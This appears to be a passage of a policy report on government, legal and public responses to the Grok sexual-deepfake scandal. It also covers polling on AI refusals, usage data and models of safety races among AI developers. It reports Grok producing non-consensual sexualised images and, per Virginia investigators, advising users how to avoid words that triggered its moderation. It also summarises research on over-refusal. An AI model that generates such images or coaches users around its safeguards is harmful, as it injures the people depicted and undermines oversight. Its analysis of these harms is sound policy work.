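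Regulators negotiated with ten developers but opened a formal investigation into xAI that could lead to a fine, which is good evidence that they distinguish between companies. The comparison is imperfect because the talks with the ten covered issues such as how they tell people about training data, and nobody had accused them of generating images that undressed strangers. The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of AI agents, so a constructive attitude did not spare them further attention.

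### France, the European Commission and California

French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, Branch (2026) of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, calls the search a shift from voluntary dialogue to criminal enforcement. But the investigation predated the image scandal. Prosecutors opened it in January 2025 over X's algorithms and added Grok later. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Proof of this would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the traffic figures are.

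The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

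Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok's risks because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right, at least for the version that replies to posts on X. If a platform could leave its own chatbot out of its risk report, the duty to assess risks would achieve little. The case was still unresolved on 3 December. Vergnolle also argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle with more disputed harms such as disinformation.

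CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that California's attorney general opened an investigation soon after Ofcom did. The attorney general then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Several other states also investigated, but none sued until late November.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. Branch believes that the company introduced broader restrictions only because of international pressure, including the formal investigations and the two bans. The dates partly support this. X announced its block on bikini edits on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and within four days of the Asian bans. But the Commission, the ICO and the Irish regulator all began their formal investigations later, so those could only have influenced what xAI did after that first block. Grok's website was still hosting deepfakes of famous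 women months later.

### The chatbots that British law missed

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users encounter each other's content. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography.

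Under the UK's Online Safety Act, X's duties on illegal content can apply when a user asks Grok on X to alter a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, because Grok posts the picture where other users can see it. Those duties generally don't apply if the user makes the same picture in the standalone Grok app and doesn't share it. If the picture is pornographic, the Act requires age checks, but these only keep children from seeing it and don't protect the woman. Ofcom said in February that it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

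The law may help explain why xAI restricted Grok on X first, since X faced a large fine and the standalone service did not. Closer press attention to X could also explain it.

The gap in the Act covered any developer whose chatbot worked in the same way as xAI's, and the government had noticed it before the scandal. Ofcom cites the technology secretary's promise to a parliamentary committee on 3 December 2025 to look at how chatbots should be regulated. Grok seems to have sped this up. In mid-February the government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, to make all AI chatbots follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Prime Minister Keir Starmer cited the action over Grok when he announced the plan. The change would also apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

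### Free-speech objections in Britain

When British ministers discussed blocking X in January, Musk accused the site's critics of looking for "any excuse for censorship". Ofcom replied that it judges whether platforms have suitable systems and does not tell them which posts to remove. It considers only users in Britain, so X could keep showing the same material elsewhere.

Musk's objection has some force against a block, which would have cut British users off from all the lawful posts on X because of one feature. Ofcom acknowledged this, calling a block a significant intervention that it was unlikely to seek routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression. The objection is much weaker against the investigation. A woman whose picture Grok has edited to show her in a bikini has usually not said anything that the state is trying to suppress. Weak safeguards can also restrict speech, since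 some women stopped posting pictures of themselves because of such abuse.

Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, is suing SpaceX, which owns X, over sexualised images of her that Grok's users made. SpaceX argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). If the court agreed, a user could avoid a privacy claim by making an image look artificial, even though such an image can still humiliate the person it shows.

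### Laws that bind every developer

Regulators can investigate a single company, but most new laws apply to all companies. Some of the laws governments now use against deepfakes and harmful chatbots predate the Grok scandal, which affected when governments used the laws more than what the laws contained.

| Measure | When it began | Connection with Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed in May 2025 | None, since it came first |
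| California's companion chatbot law | Signed in October 2025 | None; supporters pointed to cases involving ChatGPT and Meta |
| UK ban on nudification tools | Announced in December 2025 | Planned before the scandal |
| UK offence of creating intimate images without consent | Passed in 2025, in force from 6 February 2026 | The government brought it into force in response to Grok |
| UK duties for all chatbots | Under review by December 2025, announced in February 2026 | The prime minister cited Grok |
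| EU ban on nudification tools | In effect from December 2026 | The timing suggests one |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave American victims limited help in January. Its ban on publishing intimate images without consent already applied, but platforms did not have to meet its 48-hour removal deadline until May. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, which leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis. It also does not require developers to stop their models from making intimate images.

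In Britain it was already illegal to share an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI. From 6 February it also became illegal to create or request one, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) notes. Parliament had passed the offence the year before, and Wiggin's *Grok controversy* lists bringing it into force among the government's responses to the scandal. Ministers also made it a priority offence, so platforms have to take steps to prevent it as well as remove the results.

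The change also affects what Grok can do under Musk's standard, which is to obey the law of each country. Under that standard, British users could have made intimate images of a woman for their own use until 5 February but not from 6 February, although the images would have affected her in the same way on either day.

In September, Ofcom (2026) again addressed the whole industry, warning technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

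The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which was not in the original 2024 AI Act, took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old ones against X. Vergnolle has a point about X, since the Commission already had a law it could use and has not finished using it. But the new ban also covers developers of small nudification apps, which are not subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties because those apply only to very large platforms.

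State chatbot laws came from a different set of failures, at OpenAI and Meta, which both rank above xAI in the AI Safety Index. California's companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to software. It also requires measures to prevent companions from showing minors sexually explicit images. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that the bill had gained support after Adam Raine's death and the leak of Meta's guidelines on flirting with children. New York's similar law took effect in November 2025.

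### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over Grok's images. Both attorneys general, who are Democrats, used their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia had warned Musk's companies of possible legal action in October, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*. The allegations remain unproven.

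Both states claim the companies misled the public about safety. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who had not consented, including children. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia says the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

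So far, this is only Virginia's claim about xAI's motives. If the state proves it, it would be important evidence that competition led xAI to drop safeguards, but not that its rivals did the same.

Virginia's investigators also tested Grok. They found its image moderation inconsistent and say the chatbot advised users to avoid the words that triggered it. This would weaken the company's claim that users worked hard to get around its safeguards. The lawsuits describe Spicy mode as turning existing photographs of people into sexual images, but the Consumer Federation of America found in August 2025 that Grok did not offer the mode for uploaded photographs of real people. The feature may have changed, or the states may be treating several of Grok's image tools as one.

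Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk Companies Over Grok AI's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. The totals depend on what a court counts as a violation. The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta counted 75,000 violations. The same number here would bring the maximum to $187.5 million in Virginia and $1.875 billion in Oregon.

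Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful practice, whatever the company had promised. Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". Evidence of how the company worked would matter more under this argument than its advertising. Vergnolle, for example, cites a Washington Post report that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

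### The states' cases against OpenAI

More states have sued OpenAI than have sued over Grok, and they sued earlier. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

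OpenAI has much better safety grades than xAI, so the number of lawsuits does not follow the grades. One reason is that ChatGPT has far more users, about 900 million a week, while Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million a month for Grok in late 2025. Even if ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a much smaller share of its users, it could still harm more people. Lawyers also need identifiable victims with serious injuries, and the families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT had transcripts to show.

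The image scandal also had many victims, and more than a dozen people are suing SpaceX. The attorneys general still pursued other companies despite the attention on the scandal. They acted against the largest chatbot and the most notorious one within six weeks of each other.

Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, told Reuters that "in the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach". State officials don't need a new AI law to act, because consumer protection laws already cover misleading claims about any product. This helps explain why both groups of lawsuits depend so much on what the companies said.

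### Whether promises create liability

To prove deception, a state usually compares what a company told the public with how its product behaved, so a company that promised little gives the state less to compare. Suppose two chatbots each respond badly to one in a hundred distressed teenagers. One developer advertised a carefully designed version for teenagers, and the other warned everyone to expect crude and unpredictable answers. The first developer would be easier to sue for deception, even though both chatbots pose the same risk and the first developer may have tried harder to reduce it.

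If courts judged companies only by their own statements, the safest strategy would be to say less. OpenAI publishes a long behaviour specification, failure rates for its image generator and descriptions of its protections for teenagers, and a lawyer could quote any of these against it. xAI told users to expect sexual situations, which should help it defend against complaints from adults who encounter them.

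The cases so far suggest that a company can't easily avoid deception claims by promising less safety. Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's owner for deception even though the company had marketed Grok as having fewer limits. Nearly every company that wants advertisers, parents or business customers will say somewhere that its product is safe, as X did when it claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Staying silent about an important danger can also count as deception under American consumer law.

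Precise claims are also legally safer than vague ones. OpenAI said in its image card that 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts got past its filter. Readers can see from this that the filter sometimes fails, so a state would find it difficult to call the statement misleading if OpenAI reported the number honestly. A general assurance that ChatGPT is safe for children is much riskier. Lawsuits like these ought to push companies towards specific claims that they can support with evidence.

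But the same figures can hurt a company under other legal theories. A published failure rate shows that the company knew about the weakness when it released the product, which could help a plaintiff who claims the company was careless. Its lawyers might therefore remove the figures and leave only general assurances about safety. Laws that require safety frameworks reduce this temptation for severe risks, but the frameworks don't normally report how often a model produces sexual deepfakes.

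A deception claim is also an awkward way to protect the woman in the photograph. She may never have used Grok or read anything xAI said about it, in which case no promise misled her. The Oregon announcement describes Virginia's case as seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". Many of the women whom Grok undressed did have accounts, but someone could just as easily copy a picture from elsewhere. Oregon's argument about the design fits her situation better. It also treats companies the same whether they promised nothing or a great deal, which removes most of the advantage of staying silent. If it succeeds in court, companies with careful safeguards will have less to fear from publishing detailed documents about them.

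### Federal inquiries and Grok

In September 2025, before the image scandal, the FTC ordered seven companies, some strict and some lax, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The seven included Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The orders were part of a study, which lets the agency gather information without accusing anyone.

The FTC's later inquiry is more threatening, and the two companies it has confirmed subpoenaing are both near the top of the safety rankings. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives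 and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency did not name the other companies, which could include xAI.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so the FTC can act even if a company hasn't broken a promise. The agency's interest in safety incidents may also mean that Anthropic's disclosures drew its attention. Anthropic had published accounts of its models breaking into real systems, and a company that kept quiet about such an incident might not have received a subpoena. Politics could be another reason, since the administration had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic in court, but no public evidence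 connects that fight to the subpoena.

The federal government took no comparable action over Grok's images. Branch complained in February that it could have investigated or restricted Grok but had done neither, while federal agencies kept adopting the chatbot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, was testing Grok for answering questions, summarising material and drafting documents. The Department of Energy's inventory listed the testing that should precede use as still "in-progress". Under federal guidance, agencies are to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot reduce its risks.

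Branch is an advocate arguing against the administration, and part of the argument is weak. Whether Grok will undress a stranger in an image on X is poor evidence of how well it summarises a technical report. The unfinished testing is a better objection because it concerns how the laboratory was using the model.

The administration has also opposed enforcement abroad. Vergnolle reports that European regulators face intense American pressure to use the Digital Services Act less, which might make the Commission more hesitant to impose a large penalty on X. Governments can also influence safeguards through contracts. The month Branch was writing, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for insisting on two restrictions but went ahead with its plan to put Grok on its networks. Branch warns that other suppliers may conclude that political influence can substitute for safety performance.

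## What users and the public expect of AI safeguards

The states suing over Grok and ChatGPT say they are protecting consumers. In surveys, most people do want chatbots to refuse what Grok produced in January 2026. But Grok gained users during the scandal, and people tend to dislike the refusals they encounter.

### What people say AI should refuse

YouGov conducted the most useful American survey, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), in the middle of the scandal. Between 8 and 10 January, it asked 1,133 US adult citizens whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do 15 things. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov used the same list with 1,082 people between 1 and 5 April, though each saw only ten of the items.

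| Use of AI | Should not be allowed, January | Should not be allowed, April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 92% |
| "Undressed" images of children, such as in bikinis | 90% | 90% |
| Sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 89% | 88% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 84% | 85% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults, such as in bikinis | 80% | 76% |
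| Recommending how people should vote | 73% | 73% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 63% | 59% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54% | 54% |

Only 9% of Americans in the January poll would allow pictures of real adults in bikinis, the most typical images in the Grok scandal. The question didn't mention consent, so some respondents may have objected even to pictures of willing adults. It also didn't specify whether companies or the law should forbid the pictures.

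Views on these pictures differed little by party or age in January, when 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans opposed them. They differed more by sex, with 86% of women and 73% of men opposed. Views on hate speech varied more by party and age. Among Democrats, 92% opposed it, compared with 84% of Republicans. Among people over 65, 95% opposed it, compared with 78% of those aged 30 to 44.

British adults were somewhat stricter. In a YouGov survey that same month, 87% opposed "undressed" images of adults and 96% opposed those of children. In a poll of another 5,357 British adults on 13 January, at least 64% favoured making it illegal for AI companies to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent (YouGov, 2026).

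The Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, polled 6,200 American voters and found that a substantial majority of voters, and of Republicans, wanted AI companies regulated and held liable for harms (The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026)).

Most Americans don't want a chatbot to recommend how to vote. But recommending a vote is narrower than arguing a contested position, which the free-speech researchers tested. In *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by the free-speech group FIRE, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating it.

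YouGov published no question about age checks in either American poll. In April, 55% of respondents said it was a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, and 16% said it was a good idea. Many of the 55% would presumably like companies to keep children out, but the result doesn't show how many would be willing to upload a passport to prove their own age.

### Trust in the companies

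People who want limits on AI don't necessarily trust AI companies to set them. Pew Research Center found in June that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively (The Next Web, 2026). In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to TokenFeed.

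Some surveys compare companies by name. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Over the year, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States. xAI lost the most, 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six.

The image scandal may well have hurt xAI, but these figures are hardly evidence that the public punished the laxest company. The search company Perplexity had no comparable scandal and lost 5.4 points, a tenth of a point different from xAI's loss, according to a breakdown on the website Mythos. Meta AI lost 5 points and OpenAI lost 2.2, while Anthropic gained 1.4.

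In Britain, the scandal barely changed opinions of Musk or X, because they were already very low. In January, 13% of people had a favourable view of Musk and 73% had an unfavourable one, about the same as in September.

Political loyalty also affects these ratings. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, as Axios (2026) reported from its annual poll with Harris. Anthropic's gap was only one point, according to The Washington Times (2026). That small gap may reflect timing, because The Harris Poll ran the survey from 13 February to 3 March, mostly before President Trump called the company "radical left".

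### Grok's users before and after January 2026

Kantrowitz (2026) noted in the newsletter Big Technology that Grok downloads surged in January, just as news broke that it would digitally undress people on request. Based on what people told YouGov, Grok should have lost users.

Several analytics companies estimate how many people use AI apps. Aigazine cites Similarweb's figures, and Social Media Today cites AppMagic's, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. SpaceX disclosed its own count of people using Grok AI features before going public (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026)).

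| Measure of Grok | Counted by | December 2025 | January 2026 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App downloads in the month | Similarweb | 11 million | 16 million | No figure |
| App downloads in the month | AppMagic | No figure | Over 20 million | 8.3 million in April |
| Monthly app users | Similarweb | 47 million | 60 million | No figure |
| Website visits in the month | Similarweb | 271 million | 314 million | About 280 million in April |
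| Monthly users of Grok's AI features | SpaceX | 89 million | No figure | 117 million at the end of March |

The two download estimates for January differ by at least a quarter, so figures from different companies shouldn't be combined into one trend. SpaceX's number is larger partly because it covers more kinds of use. SpaceX's *S-1/A* defines a monthly user as anyone with a registered account who used the service at least once in 30 days, and the count appears to include people who used Grok inside X. App downloads miss many of the people who took part in the abuse, because a man could tag @grok under a woman's photograph on X without having the Grok app.

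Grok was already growing before the scandal. Similarweb's estimate of its monthly app users rose 14% in December and 29% in January, so its growth rate roughly doubled. Some of that acceleration was unrelated to Grok's safeguards. ChatGPT also had its biggest month ever in January, with 56 million downloads (Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*). Grok's downloads had also jumped in February 2025, without an image scandal, when it had more iPhone downloads than ChatGPT for a day, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025).

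The scandal probably accounts for part of the rest. Some people presumably installed Grok to make sexual images, and others may only have seen it in the news, but download counts don't distinguish between them. Downloads fell by about 59% between January and April, possibly because some people came for the images and lost interest once xAI restricted them. The fall could also be an ordinary burst of publicity wearing off while rivals improved. By April, Grok had dropped from second to fifth place among chatbot apps worldwide, according to JFeed, and Claude was among the apps that overtook it.

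Too few existing Grok users left in disgust at the pictures from New Year to show up in usage estimates. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* estimates that daily use of Grok worldwide was 56% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. The share of US users who stopped using the app fell to 36%, from 45% in the second quarter of 2025. Daily app users dropped from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, but that would be a very late reaction to the pictures.

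X's built-in audience explains less of this growth than one might expect. The share of Grok's US app users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters. Men made up 82% of Grok's weekly US users in February, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's and 45% of Gemini's. In a January YouGov poll, 14% of men and 5% of women said AI should be allowed to "undress" real adults, though nearly three-quarters of men were against it.

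The stricter products were growing as well. According to Apptopia estimates reported by Fortune (2026), Gemini's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 14.7% to 25.2% between January 2025 and January 2026, while Grok's rose from 1.6% to 15.2% and ChatGPT's fell. Gemini's growth suggests that users were not mainly looking for fewer limits.

Opinion and behaviour also conflict less than they first appear to. The 9% of American adults who would allow "undressed" images amount to more than 20 million people. A small fraction of them could have requested all 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Conger and colleagues counted, and Grok has users in many other countries. The abuse could therefore happen even if the large majority were sincere in their answers.

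In April, 54% of Americans said AI should not be allowed to give medical information, even if it doesn't offer a diagnosis, and 30% had used it for health advice. The two groups could be entirely different people, so these figures don't show that anyone used AI for something they thought it shouldn't be allowed to do.

### Who pays for Grok

January was also Grok's best month for app revenue, at an estimated $17 million after store fees, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*. Appfigures estimates Grok's first-year mobile revenue at $79 million, compared with $80 million for ChatGPT in its own first year, when it had far less competition.

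Few of Grok's users pay, however. SpaceX's filing listed about 1.9 million Grok subscribers in March, or 1.6% of monthly users, whereas about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because its monthly user count includes people who tried it once in a month. Social Media Today reports that another 4.4 million people paid for X Premium or Premium+, and some of them may have subscribed for the Grok features that come with those plans.

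The January surge seems to have had little effect on how many Americans pay for Grok. The research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% said they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers*. Appfigures estimates that Claude, which is stricter, earned about $2.69 per download, three times Grok's $0.89. This doesn't show that users were paying for the strictness, because Claude may attract more people who use it for work.

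More recent figures are harder to compare. By early November, SpaceX's new Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, though Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" relative to revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Because the product is new, its growth doesn't show that looser limits attracted users or that customers forgave the images.

### How people react to a refusal

Survey questions are about other people's worst requests, but in daily use people judge a safeguard by how it handles their own requests. In experiments, the wording of a refusal affects that judgment a good deal.

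For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write five kinds of reply to the same queries, and people then rated them:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to something else
- partial compliance, meaning general information without usable details
- full compliance

Of the four replies that withheld something, people liked the flat refusal least and partial compliance most. Earlier studies had similar results. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that users in a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also concludes from past user studies that people generally prefer explanations and alternatives.

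When a model partially complies, its reply contains no "I'm sorry, I can't", so the user may not realise that anything has been left out. That might be harmless if the question is about explosives, but if it is about politics, it would make the quiet suppression that worries the Oversight Board even harder to notice.

Explanations work best when refusals are rare. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varied how often a system declined to answer and whether it explained why. When refusals were infrequent, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91, but it helped less when they were frequent. Overall satisfaction was 3.21 for people who met a few explained refusals and 3.38 for people who met none, a difference of 0.17 with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about a third of a point. Well-explained refusals therefore lower overall satisfaction, but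 perhaps not by much. The system in this experiment said it was unable to answer, which people may forgive more easily than a judgment that they shouldn't have asked.

These findings help explain why over-refusal annoys people. A user with a harmless request gets no benefit from the refusal and may feel accused of wrongdoing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also cites research on "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help anyone get around a rule, even an unjust or absurd one. Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers have a similar grievance. Explaining the restriction might make it worse, because they would learn that the system had classified them as children.

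A user's dissatisfaction with a refusal doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Someone who is refused an image of a stranger undressed will be dissatisfied too. *WildReward* (2026), which trains models on feedback from real conversations, therefore uses a language model to sort refusals by whether the request was harmful. A developer that skipped this step and rewarded whatever pleased users could weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

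*Let Them Down Easy!* had people rate single replies, all written by the same model, so it did not test whether users would choose a less restricted model in a blind comparison. Someone might prefer the full answer every time and still choose the stricter product for a family computer or an office.

### Users, parents, businesses and governments

Safeguards rarely come up for most people. In YouGov's April poll, the most common use of AI was looking up the answer to a question, which 60% had done. Among Americans who had used generative AI in the past month, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT and 18.2% preferred Gemini (YouGov, 2026). Claude came fifth with 6.1%, and Grok ranked lower. Habit and quality probably explain most of that ranking.

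Parents choose chatbots for their children, so they are less annoyed by refusals than worried that a chatbot won't refuse when it should. They also have trouble judging which product is safer, since Common Sense Media gave Grok and ChatGPT for Teens the same rating.

Claude is far more popular than Grok among businesses, but not among consumers. Pew found that slightly more American adults had used Grok (8%) than Claude (6%). Fortune reported in June that only 3% of the companies whose spending Ramp tracks paid for xAI's products. About a third paid for Anthropic's in April. Safeguards could explain the gap, since a business that puts a chatbot in front of customers has good reason to fear a repeat of Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. But Claude's popularity for coding could also explain it.

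Businesses don't always want more refusals. A security firm that tests its clients' software would have little use for a model that refused every task involving a vulnerability. For some purchases, a supplier's content safeguards hardly matter. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use xAI's data centres, according to SpaceX's filing.

Governments make conflicting demands about AI safeguards. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for keeping two restrictions, while state governments are suing other AI companies for having too few. Government agencies want control over the tools they buy for their own staff, but governments also want to protect the public by limiting what everyone else can do with AI.

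### Whether Grok changed what people expect of other chatbots

People who use a permissive chatbot may come to see its rivals' ordinary refusals as unreasonable. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking the same people about rivals' limits before and after they used Grok. A more rigorous test would randomly assign people to a strict or a permissive chatbot for some weeks, then ask everyone to judge the same refusals from a third chatbot.

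YouGov's two American polls are the nearest substitute. Opposition to "undressed" images of real adults fell from 80% in January to 76% in April, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to explicit images without consent hardly changed, and opposition to "undressed" images of children didn't change. The January poll isn't a true baseline, because the pictures had already been in the news for more than a week and might have hardened opinion. Both polls asked about AI tools in general, and neither asked whether ChatGPT or Claude refuses too much.

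Republicans' views changed more, with opposition to the adult images falling from 80% to 68%. In January, 67% of Republicans had a favourable view of Musk, compared with 8% of Democrats, so some Republicans may have come to agree with him. But the April figure comes from only 203 Republicans, and across 15 questions and dozens of subgroups, a few changes of this size will appear by chance.

Attitudes to AI were also shifting for other reasons. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults became especially sceptical. This trend would make people less tolerant of a chatbot with weak safeguards, regardless of what Grok did.

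In the refusal experiment, people who had received refusals rated the system's actual answers about the same as people who had not. This is weak evidence that refusals don't noticeably change the standard people apply to answers. But this was a single short study, and weeks of using a chatbot that almost never refuses could have a stronger effect.

Grok's limited reach restricts how much the scandal could have changed public expectations. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults, conducted five months after the scandal, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Grok.

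## Is there a race to the bottom?

Grok does not seem to have changed what people expect of other chatbots. Its rivals could still have loosened their own rules for fear of losing customers to it, and several companies did loosen rules between 2023 and 2026. But a company may drop a rule simply because the rule was bad. A race to the bottom requires four things:

- A company lowers a safeguard.
- A rival's lower safeguard is one of its reasons.
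- The company expects to gain customers or time.
- The process repeats, because rivals respond with cuts of their own.

Amanda Askell and colleagues (2019), quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), call a race to the bottom a collective action problem. Their definition explains why the race is hard to stop, since everyone would be better off cooperating, but each company believes it would do better by defecting.

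### An example with two companies

Suppose two companies each earn 50 from a chatbot, and a filter against sexual deepfakes costs each of them 5. If only one drops the filter, it takes 10 in revenue from the other. For each company that drops the filter, both companies also lose 8, because the resulting scandals make people trust chatbots less. These numbers are invented.

| | B keeps the filter | B drops the filter |
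| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the filter | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 27, B earns 52 |
| A drops the filter | A earns 52, B earns 27 | A earns 34, B earns 34 |

Company A earns 7 more by dropping the filter, whatever Company B does. It saves 5 and ends up 10 better off in customers, but loses 8 in trust. B has the same incentive, so both drop the filter and earn 34 each, although they could have earned 45 each by keeping it.

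Fairly small changes would lead the company to keep the filter. It would do so if the expected penalty for dropping it were above 7, as with a fine of 80 and a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it. It would also keep the filter if fewer customers switched, so that it gained less than 3 from its rival.

The incentive to drop the filter also depends on who bears the loss of trust. When either company drops the filter, the two lose 16 in total, but the company responsible bears only half of that. If it bore all 16, dropping the filter would leave it 1 worse off.

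*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) describes this kind of shared reputation in the AI industry, where one company's equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt every company. Trout also argues that market forces discipline companies better for product accidents and small risks than for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A teenager harmed by a chatbot is its user, and the parents can choose another chatbot. The woman in the photograph may never have been a customer, so the market gives companies less reason to protect her.

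The two companies could agree to keep the filter. But Felstead warns that US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would be beneficial and a lawsuit unlikely. A law requiring the filter would avoid this problem.

### Models of a race to build AI

The theory of AI races began with a different worry, about who would build the first extremely powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build it. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

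The teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the two effects balance when each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race to build AI in which teams repeatedly cut their precautions a little in response to one another. Suppose capability matters as much as skimping on safety in winning the race, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while five choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it to 60%. If two teams know each other's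 capabilities, the risk is 67% instead of 50%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

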